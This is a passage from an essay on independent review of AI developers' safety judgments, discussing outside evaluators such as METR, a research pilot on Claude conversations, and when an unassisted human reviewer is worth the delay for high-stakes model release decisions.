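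Outside evaluators can go further, because they also don't share the staff's pay or workplace. The best recent example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. With access to internal data, METR concluded that the company's own August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Staff who agree with one another might miss that kind of error. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important part.

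In an earlier pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes limits on the company's right to review what the groups published. This arrangement gives outsiders more freedom, though the company still decides who gets the data. Evaluators who use the same model as the company's staff to think through their findings would also be less independent than they look.

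The obvious objection is that this is slow and wastes expertise. The people who use a model most usually know the most about it, and a reviewer who avoids it may not understand what it can do. Review is already a bottleneck in software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so much of the gain in coding speed never reached the finished product. Requiring an unassisted reviewer for every AI-assisted judgment would slow review further, and could make people less safe if it delayed a fix for a known danger.

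The objection is right about most decisions. If an independent review takes a week of someone's time and changes one decision in fifty, it is worth doing only when a wrong decision would do more harm than losing fifty weeks of work. Few choices about how to label a chart meet that threshold, but a decision to release a model that might help someone build a weapon easily does. Daniel can still contribute by writing down his judgment and his reasons. The reviewer can reach her own judgment from the raw results, and the two of them can then find out why they differ. If she has missed something that he learned from months of using the model, she should change her mind.
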